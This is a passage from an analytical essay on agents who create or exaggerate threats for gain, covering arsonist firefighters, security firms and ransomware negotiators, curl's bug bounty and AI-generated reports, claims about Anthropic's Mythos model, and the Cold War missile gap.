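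A chief can use an odd pattern only to decide where to look. The evidence that identified particular people usually came from records they did not control, such as the phone logs and GPS trackers in Sicily and, in Pennsylvania, license-plate readers that had photographed Sholly's car near two of the fires. Colleagues also helped identify suspects. In 2001 a seasonal firefighter in California's Cleveland National Forest insisted there was a fire near the station when nobody else could see or smell one, then guided the crew to it. His colleagues became suspicious, investigators watched him for five weeks, and he eventually pleaded guilty to setting two fires.

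A chief who suspects one of his own firefighters may be reluctant to report him, because the report invites an investigation of the whole department and, if he is wrong, damages an innocent person. This is a good reason to have outsiders investigate. State agents and investigators from a neighboring department handled the Ramer case, in which the chief himself was a suspect. *Moore, TX, Firefighter Charged with Setting Multiple Blazes* (Nicol, 2026) reports that fire officers in Moore called in state investigators after a rash of fires, and that the state fire marshal's office charged an 18-year-old member of the department with 16 counts of arson. Those charges are unproven.

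Arson investigators, like fire crews, can set fires themselves. John Orr set many fires while he was the chief arson investigator for the fire department in Glendale, California. A jury convicted him over a store fire that killed four people. Officials believe they might never have caught him without a fingerprint that other investigators recovered from a partly burned device at a craft store fire.

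### What flat pay leaves in place

After the Ragusa arrest, Antonio Brizzi, the head of the Italian firefighters' union Conapo, called the link between more call-outs and more earnings dangerous. He told Adnkronos (*Incendi*, 2017) that real volunteers work for free, and complained that lawmakers had confirmed the paid arrangement only a month earlier. His union represents career firefighters, who have their own reasons to dislike cheap substitutes, but he was right about the incentive. He also said the service was 3,314 firefighters short of its planned 32,000, which helps explain why the arrangement survived. English magistrates had tolerated payment per conviction for much the same reason.

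A fixed wage, or no wage, would have removed the Sicilian squad's reason to invent stray animals, but it would not have deterred the man in North Carolina who liked putting fires out. Around Pearl River, Louisiana, firefighters burned eight abandoned homes out of boredom, then returned to their stations and waited for the call. For people like this, the gain $B$ is responding to the fire, so the fire department provides it every time it sends them out.

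The German nurse Niels Högel injected patients with heart drugs so that he could resuscitate them, and he had no financial reason to do it either. A court convicted him of 85 murders in 2019. Long before that, staff at his first hospital, in Oldenburg, drew up a list showing that he was on duty for a suspiciously large share of the emergencies, and the hospital let him leave with a good reference. Deaths in intensive care at his next hospital, in Delmenhorst, then roughly doubled.

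A principal could try to withhold the response, for example by sending a different crew whenever a firefighter reports a fire near his own station. That would take away both the excitement and the pay. But dispatchers send the nearest crew to save time, and when the fire is real, someone could lose a house because of the delay. The IAFC suggests a less disruptive measure, telling recruits frankly how few fires they can expect to fight.

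## Security firms and responders who create or invent threats

A fire crew goes out only when there is a fire or someone reports one, but a computer security firm can sell protection to people who have never been attacked, if they are worried enough. A firm can increase that worry by attacking someone, reporting an infection that does not exist, or exaggerating real attacks. Exaggeration is often just advertising, whereas attacking computers is a crime and selling a cure for an imaginary virus is fraud.

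### A hospital attack as a sales pitch

Vikas Singla was the chief operating officer of Securolytics, an Atlanta company that sold network security to health-care providers. On September 27, 2018, he attacked two sites of Gwinnett Medical Center in Georgia. The HIPAA Journal's *IT Security Company COO Pleads Guilty to Conducting Cyberattack to Win Business* reports that he disabled more than 200 phones on a system staff relied on in "code blue" emergencies, typically cardiac arrests. He also copied the personal details of about 300 patients and printed them on more than 200 hospital printers, along with the message "WE OWN YOU".

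A few days later, to make other hospitals aware of the attack, Singla posted 43 messages about it on Twitter, each with a patient's name, sex and date of birth. Securolytics then emailed potential clients, "offering its services, and noting the recent attack", according to the plea agreement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Executive Pleads Guilty to Hacking Hospitals*. Bracken reports in *Inside Job* that the sales strategy did not work.

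Prosecutors charged him in June 2021, almost three years after the attack, and he eventually admitted one of 18 counts. Becker's Hospital Review's *IT security exec sentenced for cyberattack on Georgia hospital* reports that a judge gave him two years of home detention after he paid more than $800,000 in restitution, which roughly covered the hospital's losses. Prosecutors had agreed to recommend home detention and probation because he had a rare, incurable cancer, so the sentence is a poor guide to what a healthy defendant could expect.

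An unusually high number of call-outs exposed the Sicilian firefighters. A security firm that attacks one hospital to frighten others into becoming customers leaves no similar excess in its records, because its new customers look like anyone else who has read the news.

### Negotiators who worked for the attackers

Ransomware attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. Some victims hire a specialist firm to negotiate. In 2023 Angelo Martino did this work for one such firm, DigitalMint, while secretly working with BlackCat, a ransomware group. He told the attackers how much his clients were willing to pay and how much their insurance would cover, and the attackers paid him for it.

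Five of Martino's clients paid ransoms. American Banker's *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators* gives the amounts from court filings: $26.8 million from a nonprofit, $25.7 million from a financial firm, $16.5 million from a hospitality company, $6.1 million from a retailer and $213,000 from a medical company. CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months* reproduces part of the hospitality negotiation. Martino offered $1 million in a chat that the client could read, calling it "a very serious offer", and told the attackers in a private channel to keep refusing. The five clients paid about $75 million in total, but this does not measure the damage he did, because nobody knows what they would have paid with an honest negotiator.

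Martino also attacked companies himself, with his DigitalMint colleague Kevin Martin and Ryan Goldberg, an incident response manager at another firm, Sygnia. In 2023 they used BlackCat's software against five more companies, one of which paid about $1.2 million. BlackCat's administrators took 20%, which left roughly $320,000 for each of the three men. According to the US Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*, Martino received 70 months in prison in July 2026, a few weeks after the other two received four years each.

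Unlike Singla, these men wanted the ransom. Prosecutors did not allege that they were seeking work for their employers, or that DigitalMint knew what Martino was doing. Their case was more a conflict of interest than an attempt to win business. That difference may not have mattered to Martino's clients, who relied on him to reduce the ransom when he earned more if it rose.

DigitalMint said it had run background checks and met industry standards. It learned of the investigation from the Justice Department in April 2025, two years after the leaks began. The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences* lists the controls DigitalMint then added. All negotiations now run on platforms that keep an auditable log, a founder oversees them, and the Department of Homeland Security receives the negotiators' details.

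A log of the official chat would have shown Martino negotiating for his client. He betrayed the client through a channel inside BlackCat's system that his employer could not see. A careful reviewer might have noticed that the attackers in the hospitality case said they knew about the insurance, but attackers can also find a policy in the files they steal.

Clients can refuse to hire a negotiator whose fee rises with the ransom, which removes an obvious temptation. A flat fee would not have stopped Martino, however, because his extra money came from the attackers. A client could also hide its insurance limit from the negotiator and authorize one offer at a time. The negotiator would then have less information to sell to the attackers, but would also give worse advice.

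Other firms allegedly profited by promising victims that they need not pay a ransom. In October 2026 prosecutors charged Zohar Pinhasi, the owner of a Florida company called MonsterCloud, with fraud. They say he claimed to have special tools for unlocking files but secretly paid the attackers about $8 million and charged his clients $19 million. Greig (2026), in *DOJ charges ransomware recovery CEO for secretly paying hackers*, notes that the news organization ProPublica had exposed MonsterCloud in 2019. Pinhasi denied lying to clients and said his methods were a trade secret. If the charges are true, the bad publicity did not stop him. The indictment includes a 2023 case in which he allegedly paid an attacker $8,200 and charged the client $150,000.

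The FBI used a quicker test on another Florida recovery firm. In June 2026 its agents posed as both a company with locked files and the attacker who had locked them. The firm's co-founder, Juan Ricardo Palacio Escobar, allegedly paid the fake attacker about $6,000 and charged the fake company about $13,260 (Markovic, 2026, *Data recovery firm co-founder accused of cashing in on ransomware victims*). He too is only accused. Because the agents played both parties, they could see the whole transaction, which a real victim never can.

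### Scans that always find something

Investigators can test a virus scan in a similar way, by running it on a computer that they know is clean.

In 2008 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Innovative Marketing and its associates, who sold programs such as WinFixer and XP Antivirus. According to the FTC, their web advertisements showed a fake scan of the visitor's computer, always reported problems, and offered to fix them for $39.95 or more. Over a million people paid. In 2012 a federal court ordered one of the defendants, Kristy Ross, to pay more than $163 million.

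From 2009 to 2016, Office Depot, a large American retail chain, offered customers a free "PC Health Check" using software from Support.com. Staff first asked whether the computer had problems such as slowness, crashes or pop-up advertisements. The FTC alleged that if the customer said yes to any of these, the program reported symptoms of malware regardless of what the scan found. The store could then sell a repair. Customers already suspected that something was wrong, so the result would have seemed plausible.

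In 2016 a Seattle television station took brand-new computers to several stores, and staff at most of them reported symptoms of infection. Office Depot stopped using the program soon afterwards. In 2019 it agreed to pay $25 million, and Support.com $10 million, to settle the FTC's case. The test was cheap and needed no technical skill, yet the program had been in use for about seven years before the station ran it. Customers would not have done the same test by accident, because nobody takes in a computer that is working perfectly for a check. Doctors and mechanics who sell the treatments or repairs they recommend have a similar advantage.

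Independent laboratories already test antivirus products on harmless files as well as malicious ones. The harmless files are needed to detect invented threats, because a product that flags every file would pass a test that used only malicious ones.

### Why curl stopped paying for flaws

Many software makers pay outsiders to report security flaws, through programs called bug bounties. The curl project, which maintains a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, started one in 2019. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) lists rewards of $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, said this was why "every report is labeled critical".

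curl's bug bounty worked well for several years. Stenberg reports in *The pressure* and earlier posts that it paid a little over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. More than 15% of reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. People were asking AI systems to find a flaw and submitting whatever came back. One report from May 2025 was about a function that did not exist in curl and included a fabricated record of a debugging session.

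In the earlier formula, the reporter's cost $c$ had dropped almost to zero. The penalty $F$ was also close to zero, since a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. Even a 1% chance of winning $500 is worth $5, so sending the report made sense. Public ridicule helped a little, but when Stenberg asked reporters to declare their use of AI, people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports.

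Some people suggested charging a fee to submit a report, but Stenberg rejected the idea as complicated to run and likely to put off honest reporters. The fee would also have had to be fairly high to work. About one in twenty reports succeeded in 2025, so a $500 reward was worth $25 per report on average, and a $10 fee would have deterred only people who knew their reports were worse than average.

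The project ended the bounty on January 31, 2026, and moved its reports from HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounty programs, to GitHub. Reports fell in the first two weeks, though junk still arrived (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*). In March the project returned to HackerOne without the rewards, and the reports changed. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, writes that the share of reports confirmed is back to about 15 or 16%, the number of reports has doubled, and nearly every report shows signs of AI. By late spring the team was receiving more than one report a day.

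Most of the evidence suggests that the improvement came from better AI tools rather than the end of the bounty. Maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had seen the same improvement, which curl's decision cannot explain. The bounty also doesn't fully explain the earlier flood of reports. Ruby, Node and Rails paid bounties too and saw no meaningful increase in reports over the same year, while someone at Stenberg's February talk described a 600% increase at a project that had never paid for reports. Ending the bounty probably discouraged some people who were guessing, but nobody can tell how many.

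The maintainers have their own incentive to call a flaw harmless, because doing so saves them work. They decide which reports count as vulnerabilities, and they recently made it harder for minor ones to qualify. Since October 26, 2026, they have handled minor reports in public, where anyone can dispute their decisions. They made this change mainly to share the work, but it also makes flaws harder to hide.

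Some of curl's maintainers also sell paid support for it, and might gain if its users were more frightened. In July 2026 the team refused all vulnerability reports for a month so that it could rest, but promised to keep serving paying customers. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts, Stenberg notes that this could have pushed worried companies into buying support contracts, though none did.

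### How one answer becomes $10 billion

Security companies often quote totals for the cost of cybercrime, and many of these totals come from surveys. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, explains why survey-based totals can be far too high even if no one lies.

If a survey of 1,000 people is used to estimate losses among 200 million adults, each respondent represents 200,000 people. A single unverified claim of a $50,000 loss then adds $10 billion to the national estimate, though the respondent may have misremembered the sum or typed an extra zero. Errors in the other direction don't cancel this out, because reported losses can't fall below zero but can be exaggerated without limit. Florêncio and Herley found that a few very large answers, sometimes only one or two, made up most of the total in most of the surveys they examined.

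Surveys can be badly wrong even when everyone answers honestly, because a few victims bear most of the losses. Suppose one in 10,000 of a country's 200 million adults loses $50,000 and nobody else loses anything. The true total is $1 billion. About nine in ten surveys of 1,000 adults will include no victims and show no losses, and the rest will give an estimate of at least $10 billion. The average of many surveys would be about right, but a company that sells security software has little reason to publish the ones that found nothing.

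To check a figure like this, a buyer can ask the vendor how many respondents reported any loss, how much of the total came from the largest answer, and whether anyone verified that answer. If the vendor won't say, the figure is useless for deciding how much to spend. Counts of actual complaints avoid the need to scale up survey answers to a whole population. The US Department of Justice says that Americans reported over $20 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, 26% more than the year before. Those losses are still self-reported, and the count leaves out victims who never complained. Governments have similar problems when they estimate foreign threats, and some of their budgets depend on those estimates.

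### Anthropic's warning about Mythos

On April 7, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at hacking to release to the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access so that they could repair their software first. By calling the model dangerous, Anthropic also told customers that it was powerful. But this was an expensive way to advertise, because Anthropic was turning away buyers and offering up to $100 million in free use of its models.

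Stenberg was among the skeptics. Someone with access ran Mythos on curl's code and sent him a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, his team accepted one, which was of low severity. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, called the hype "primarily marketing", though he also said that modern AI tools in general are far better at finding flaws than older software. Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes another skeptic, who objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves.

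Some outsiders were soon able to test Claude Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did so, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up from earlier ones. However, Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

The fullest review is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It separates finding software flaws from exploiting them, which means building tools that use the flaws to break in. Anthropic's announcement had praised the two skills together. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the recent trend and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The margins of error are wide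 (3 to 13 months for Mythos and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5), but both models were ahead of the trend even at the low end.

Epoch found much less evidence of a leap in the ability to find flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 major organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But those organizations were also spending far more on the search, partly with free credits from Anthropic, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Epoch thinks Mythos is better at this mostly because it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws matter.

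The critics had conflicts of interest too. AISLE, a company that sells an AI tool for finding flaws, showed that much cheaper models could recognize bugs that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, cited this work when he called Mythos marketing hype. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that Schneier is an adviser to AISLE. It adds that AISLE gave the models the relevant code and hints about what to look for. All eight models found the simpler bug, but only one fully identified the subtler one. When another company, Semgrep, told earlier models to look for vulnerabilities in the right files without hints, they found neither bug.

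Stenberg's result is better evidence because he had no rival product to sell, but flaws are unusually hard to find in curl, where other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in less than a year. At Firefox, by contrast, Mythos found 271 of the 423 security flaws fixed in April. Anthropic's warning therefore seems accurate about exploiting flaws but possibly overstated about finding them.

Outside review also depends on which version of a model the reviewer gets to test. Epoch found that some comparisons showing GPT-5.5 level with Mythos used an early version of Mythos, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Several older tests were also too easy to separate the two models. Both problems made Anthropic's claim look more exaggerated than it was. A vendor could also make its claims look better supported than they are by giving reviewers a better version than its customers get.

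Curl's maintainers have continued to check each of Anthropic's findings. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used the company's new scanning service to find a flaw in curl that could, in rare conditions, let an attacker run code on a user's machine. It was the first flaw the project had rated high severity since 2023. In November the service sent the project 45 more vulnerability reports. The maintainers confirmed five vulnerabilities, all minor, and classed 36 of the reports as ordinary bugs. One of the remaining reports recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it described.

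## The US Air Force and the missile gap

In the late 1950s the US Air Force estimated how many nuclear missiles the Soviet Union would soon have, and also asked Congress for money to counter them. Its estimates were far too high. Belief in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), helped John F. Kennedy's campaign for president in 1960. Satellite photographs then showed that the Soviets had hardly any ICBMs.

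The Air Force had a reason to exaggerate the Soviet missile force, just as a security vendor has a reason to exaggerate the cost of cybercrime. But the CIA, the Army and the Navy also overestimated the Soviet force, even though the Army and Navy stood to lose money if Congress believed the high estimates.

### From bombers to missiles

The dispute began over aircraft in July 1955, when American attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bison bombers. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many. They calculated from the factory's floor space and the usual growth of aircraft production that the Soviets could have about 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s. They also thought the Soviets would need about 500 to hit all their American targets, which seemed to confirm the estimate.

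Official directives left military analysis to the armed services, but the CIA's economists entered the field by estimating Soviet spending on weapons. In photographs of Bison bombers, they found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The Air Force had assumed that the factory built bombers in batches of ten, but it was evidently building them in batches of five, and so producing about half as many. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells this story in a chapter included in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection on the episode.

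The Air Force held to its estimate of Soviet bombers until October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The estimators then decided that the Soviets had chosen missiles over bombers. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence essentially changed the word "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number 500.

Historians disagree about whether the Air Force was already forecasting more Soviet missiles than the CIA in late 1957. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives forecasts from that time of 500 missiles in 1960 from the Air Force and 100 from the CIA. Kaplan writes that both accepted an estimate of 500 by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if the Soviets rushed. The CIA could have expected 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 by the end of 1962, so the two accounts conflict over the Air Force's forecast. Leonard Parkinson and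 Logan Potter, in another history in the CIA collection, date the agencies' dispute to the estimates prepared in late 1959, which supports Kaplan.

By the summer of 1958, the CIA's missile specialists had noticed that the Soviets had test-fired only six ICBMs and then paused. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that there had been many more tests. Convair had found that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready, so Lanphier reasoned that the Soviets must have carried out more than six if they were about to deploy 100 missiles. The low number of tests could also have meant that they were not about to deploy 100. An Air Force colonel investigated Lanphier's claim and found no hidden tests.

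By early 1960 the CIA had cut its forecast for the end of that year to 36 missiles. The Arms Control Association counts two deployed by then. Later CIA analysis found four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961. The Federation of American Scientists' *R-7* notes that missiles also stood on alert at the test range, so the CIA's count of four may include launchers there.

The agencies disagreed more about later years. The table gives their forecasts for mid-1963, when the Soviet Union actually had 91 launchers.

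| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | 200 or 350 (accounts differ) |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |

### What the Soviets could do and what they would do

Until 1960, official estimates gave the number of missiles the Soviets could deploy if they chose to. Part of the gap came from politicians comparing this number with the number the United States planned to deploy and treating the difference as a forecast. In 1959, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

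In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the new estimate dealt with what the Soviets would probably do, while earlier ones had dealt with what they theoretically could do. On that basis, he said, there was no missile gap. He was right, but it was an election year and the threat had shrunk just as the administration redefined it. A week later Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing to find out why "the yardstick" had changed. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, replied that his analysts also had more evidence about the Soviet program.

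The new method was also inaccurate. The same estimate projected 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, when there were actually four. Analysts had to guess Soviet intentions to predict what the Soviets would probably do, and they assumed that the Soviets, who were still testing their first ICBM, meant to deploy it widely. But the missile needed enormous support facilities and could not stay fueled for long, and the Soviets had decided to build only a few.

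Caspar Weinberger, Defense Secretary for most of the 1980s, defended worst-case estimates by saying "You can't afford to be wrong". Hafemeister (1997), in *Reflections on the GAO Report on the Nuclear Triad*, asks how Congress is then to know what to believe. Weinberger's argument is a good reason to buy more defense than the likeliest threat requires, but the analyst is rarely the only person who adds a safety margin. Suppose the best guess is 100 missiles. If the analyst, a general and a committee each in turn raise the figure by half, the country prepares for 338 missiles without anyone having lied. If the analyst instead reports both the likely and the worst case, whoever sets the budget can add the margin once.

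The order in which an estimate presents its projections also matters. In 1999 US intelligence agencies gave both "most likely" and "could" projections of foreign missile threats, but according to the Arms Control Association they led with the worst case. They warned that Iran could test an ICBM in the latter half of the next decade, but Iran had tested none by 2010. The agencies could fairly reply that they had only said "could", but that wording also means nobody can hold them to the forecast.

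### Looking for missiles that were not there

The CIA's skeptics had to show that the suspected Soviet missiles did not exist. In early 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected launch sites, after pressing the Air Force to hand over its closely held list. The group could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, a workforce that would have been hard to overlook.

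The Air Force replied that the United States had not looked everywhere, which was true. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and missiles, went further, claiming that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. No amount of searching could refute this, because the officers would expect to see empty fields if the missiles were hidden.

American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union when the Soviets shot one down on May 1, 1960, which ended the flights. That August, a satellite in the secret CORONA program returned more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights together. The following spring, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax.

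In June 1961 most agencies still estimated 50 to 100 launchers, and the Air Force at least 120. Better photographs that summer showed that many suspected sites either were not missile sites or were barely under construction. In September the agencies cut the official figure to between 10 and 25. The Air Force still dissented, predicting a much faster build-up, which photographs could neither confirm nor rule out.

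It helped that President Eisenhower had given the job to the CIA, which had no missiles to buy. The CIA gained authority over military intelligence as it proved the Air Force wrong, but this rewarded it for finding errors. A panel that included outside engineers and military officers reviewed the same evidence and also concluded that there were no more than 25 working launch pads.

### Niskanen's budget-seeking bureau

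William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the Defense Department, offered a general theory of such behavior in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that the head of a government bureau wants the largest budget he can get. In his model, the bureau is the only supplier of its service, and only its head knows what the service costs. *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (Miller and Moe, 1983) sets out the mathematics.

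Suppose Congress values $Q$ squadrons of bombers at $100Q - Q^2$ million dollars, and they cost $20Q + Q^2$ million. The net benefit is

$$80Q - 2Q^2,$$

which is greatest at 20 squadrons, worth $1.6 billion and costing $800 million. The bureau prefers to expand until costs have used up the entire value, at 40 squadrons. These are worth $2.4 billion and cost $2.4 billion, so the country spends three times as much and ends up with no net benefit. With curves of this shape, a bureau that expands until its costs use up its budget produces twice the best amount. If extra squadrons lose all value to Congress before that point, the bureau stops there and has money left over to waste.

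Niskanen's bureau exploits its knowledge of costs. The Air Force also supplied estimates of the threat, so it could influence how much Congress valued bombers. If an inflated estimate raises the 100 in the example to 140, the bureau can expand to 60 squadrons and its budget doubles to $4.8 billion.

One objection is that civil servants cannot take home what their bureau doesn't spend, so it is unclear why they would want a bigger budget. Niskanen revised the theory in 1975 to say that they seek income and perks, including an easier job. *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (Weimer, 2013) adds that Niskanen later accepted that some officials are zealots for their bureau's work, and said he had been a zealot for efficiency himself. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials would rather run a small, elite agency close to power than a large one full of routine problems.

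Weimer calls the evidence for the theory mixed. One early test, *Budget-Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981), compared the theory's predictions about the demand for public services and public-sector labor with existing research and found no support for either.

Miller and Moe object that the legislature in Niskanen's model is far too passive. They argue that real legislatures deserve most of the blame for overspending, because they make the final decisions on budgets and choose how closely to supervise a bureau. The missile gap fits this argument well. Symington and Kennedy wanted evidence that Eisenhower had neglected the country's defenses, and they relied on the highest figures available. Eisenhower took an active role too. He had an aide find out what had become of the bomber gap, and the answer made him doubt the missile gap. Checking an estimator's previous forecast is among the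 easiest safeguards to apply.

### Interest or honest error

The forecasts of August 1960 show roughly how much of the overestimate came from the Air Force's self-interest and how much from ignorance that all the services shared. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had a reason to make the Soviet missile force look small, but they still expected about 50 missiles by mid-1961, more than 12 times the true number. The Air Force expected about 200, four times as many as the Army and Navy did. In proportional terms, shared ignorance therefore accounted for more of the error in these near-term forecasts than the difference between the services did.

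In the forecasts for mid-1963, the proportions were reversed. The Army and Navy forecast was about 2.2 times too high, and the Air Force's was 3.5 times as high as theirs. A service's interests may affect distant forecasts more because there is less evidence to constrain those forecasts. But the services also differed in outlook. The head of naval intelligence had worked on nuclear materials at Oak Ridge during the war, and for years he refused to believe that the Soviets could have built an atomic bomb.

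The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev partly caused the shared ignorance. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. When he announced in February 1959 that mass production had begun, CIA analysts accepted it as fact. He may also have known how well the bluff was working. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian John Prados describes a Soviet spy on the staff of the Joint Chiefs who had access to the American estimates.

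Kaplan told the same audience that CIA analysts with no stake in the Air Force budget were afraid to suggest that the Soviets might have only a dozen missiles. Nearly everyone in American intelligence believed that the Soviets were seeking the ability to strike first, and so small a force would have contradicted that belief.

The Air Force's use of the estimates is better evidence of self-interest than the estimates themselves. Its leaders came to agree that Soviet missiles could destroy American bombers on the ground. This justified buying more bombers to replace the losses and keeping some in the air, which wore them out sooner, so new models were needed earlier. But the Air Force resisted putting the bombers in hardened underground shelters. Officers said this might cost $10 billion and still not protect the planes from radiation. If they had mainly been worried about losing bombers, they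 would probably have shown more interest in shelters. Kaplan thinks the officers feared that shelters would weaken the case for the other programs.

Many officers no doubt believed their own figures. In a conversation that Kennedy secretly taped as president, his Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, blamed the myth on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon". Kennedy replied that he had helped spread it himself, as "a patriotic and misguided man".

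### The underestimates that followed

Penkovskiy had also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have a great many missiles, and in the 1960s it built them faster than the Americans expected. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers, taken from the Defense Secretaries' annual statements for 1962 to 1972, with what the Soviets later deployed. According to Rovner's *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (2008), the low end of the forecasts never exceeded the actual number, and the high end exceeded it only nine times.

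Many of the 51 forecasts covered the same build-up and repeated the same mistake, so they are weaker evidence than 51 independent forecasts would be. But in 1976, three current and former intelligence officers reviewed ten years of estimates and agreed that their colleagues had failed to convey how determined the Soviets were to build a large force. They also found errors in the other direction, such as overestimates of how fast the Soviets would deploy missile defenses.

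Paul Nitze, a former senior defense official, thought analysts had underestimated Soviet strength because they felt guilty about the missile gap and did not want to start another arms race. The historian Richard Pipes blamed the analysts' assumption that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. If Nitze was right, a principal who punishes only exaggeration should expect to hear about real threats too late.

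### Team B

Critics of the low estimates wanted outsiders to write a competing one. In 1975 a board of presidential advisers on intelligence proposed this to President Ford, but the CIA's director, William Colby, objected and Ford put the idea aside. The next year Ronald Reagan challenged Ford for the Republican nomination and attacked him as soft on the Soviet Union. In May 1976 a new CIA director, George H. W. Bush, approved the competing estimate. Rovner argues that the White House let it go ahead to placate the right wing of the party.

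The outside experts, called Team B, were all known hawks, led by Pipes. They could see the same secret evidence as the CIA's analysts, but they used little of it in their report on Soviet aims and devoted much of the report to attacking earlier estimates. They predicted that the Soviets would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had 235. They rejected the CIA's view that the SS-16 mobile missile would remain a modest program, but the Soviets never deployed it. They repeated the monastery argument when they found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

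Richard Lehman, a senior intelligence officer, called the panel on Soviet aims "a team of howling right-wingers" but thought the technical debate about air defenses was useful. In that debate, however, Team B concluded that the Soviets might already be able to stop most, if not all, American bombers. Hafemeister calls this conclusion obviously wrong.

Rivalry had worked much better in the 1950s. The CIA and the Air Force disagreed about how many bombers came off a particular production line, a question that tail numbers could help settle, and the Army and Navy had reasons to argue for low figures. Team B's members all leaned toward high estimates, and Air Force intelligence was already arguing their side in the official estimates. A second outside panel that expected lower numbers would have made the contest fairer.

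Recorded dissents also help only the people who see them. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors, including RAND, a research organization that worked for the Air Force. RAND's analysts then saw only the Air Force's figures. They checked their conclusions against a range they thought was cautious, 150 to 250 Soviet missiles, unaware that some agencies expected only 50.

### Auditors and analytic standards

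The Soviet build-up of the 1970s created a new and growing sense of vulnerability in the United States, which Podvig (2008) describes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*. The "window" was a period when Soviet missiles would supposedly be able to destroy American ones in their silos.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the claim in 1993 and found it overstated in three ways. It did not account for the American submarines and bombers that would have survived to retaliate, or for the warning systems that would have detected the attack. It also relied on a combination of the highest estimates of Soviet missiles' accuracy, explosive power and reliability. If each estimate independently had a one-in-ten chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be one in a thousand.

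The GAO was well placed to judge because it had no weapons to sell and could read classified test data. But the Defense Department refused to give it critical reliability data on one of the main American missiles. The GAO also reported its findings after the Soviet Union had collapsed, too late to affect most of the spending. One finding was that the B-2 bomber had been designed to get past air defenses that the Soviets never deployed.

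American intelligence analysts now work under a directive, first issued in 2007, that requires them to explain their uncertainties, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. It also assigns probabilities to words such as "likely", which means 55 to 80 per cent. These standards would have made it harder to mistake "could deploy" for "will deploy", but an estimate can admit uncertainty and still be wrong. In its June estimate, the CIA (1961) explained why the evidence allowed differing judgments; one reason was that American experience with missiles was a limited guide to Soviet plans. The majority's range of 50 to 100 launchers still did not include the true number, which was four.

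The directive applies to analysts, but political leaders can inflate threats too. Rovner compared how American and British leaders treated intelligence on Vietnam, the Soviet Union and Iraq. He found that domestic politics explained the manipulation of estimates better than agency structure or personalities did. Leaders who had publicly committed to a controversial policy had a strong reason to press for intelligence that supported it, so in those cases the principal wanted the exaggeration.

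## Police who cause the emergency or the crime they act on

Congress had months to question the Air Force's missile forecasts. A police officer outside an apartment can decide within seconds that there is an emergency, and that decision allows him to kick in the door.

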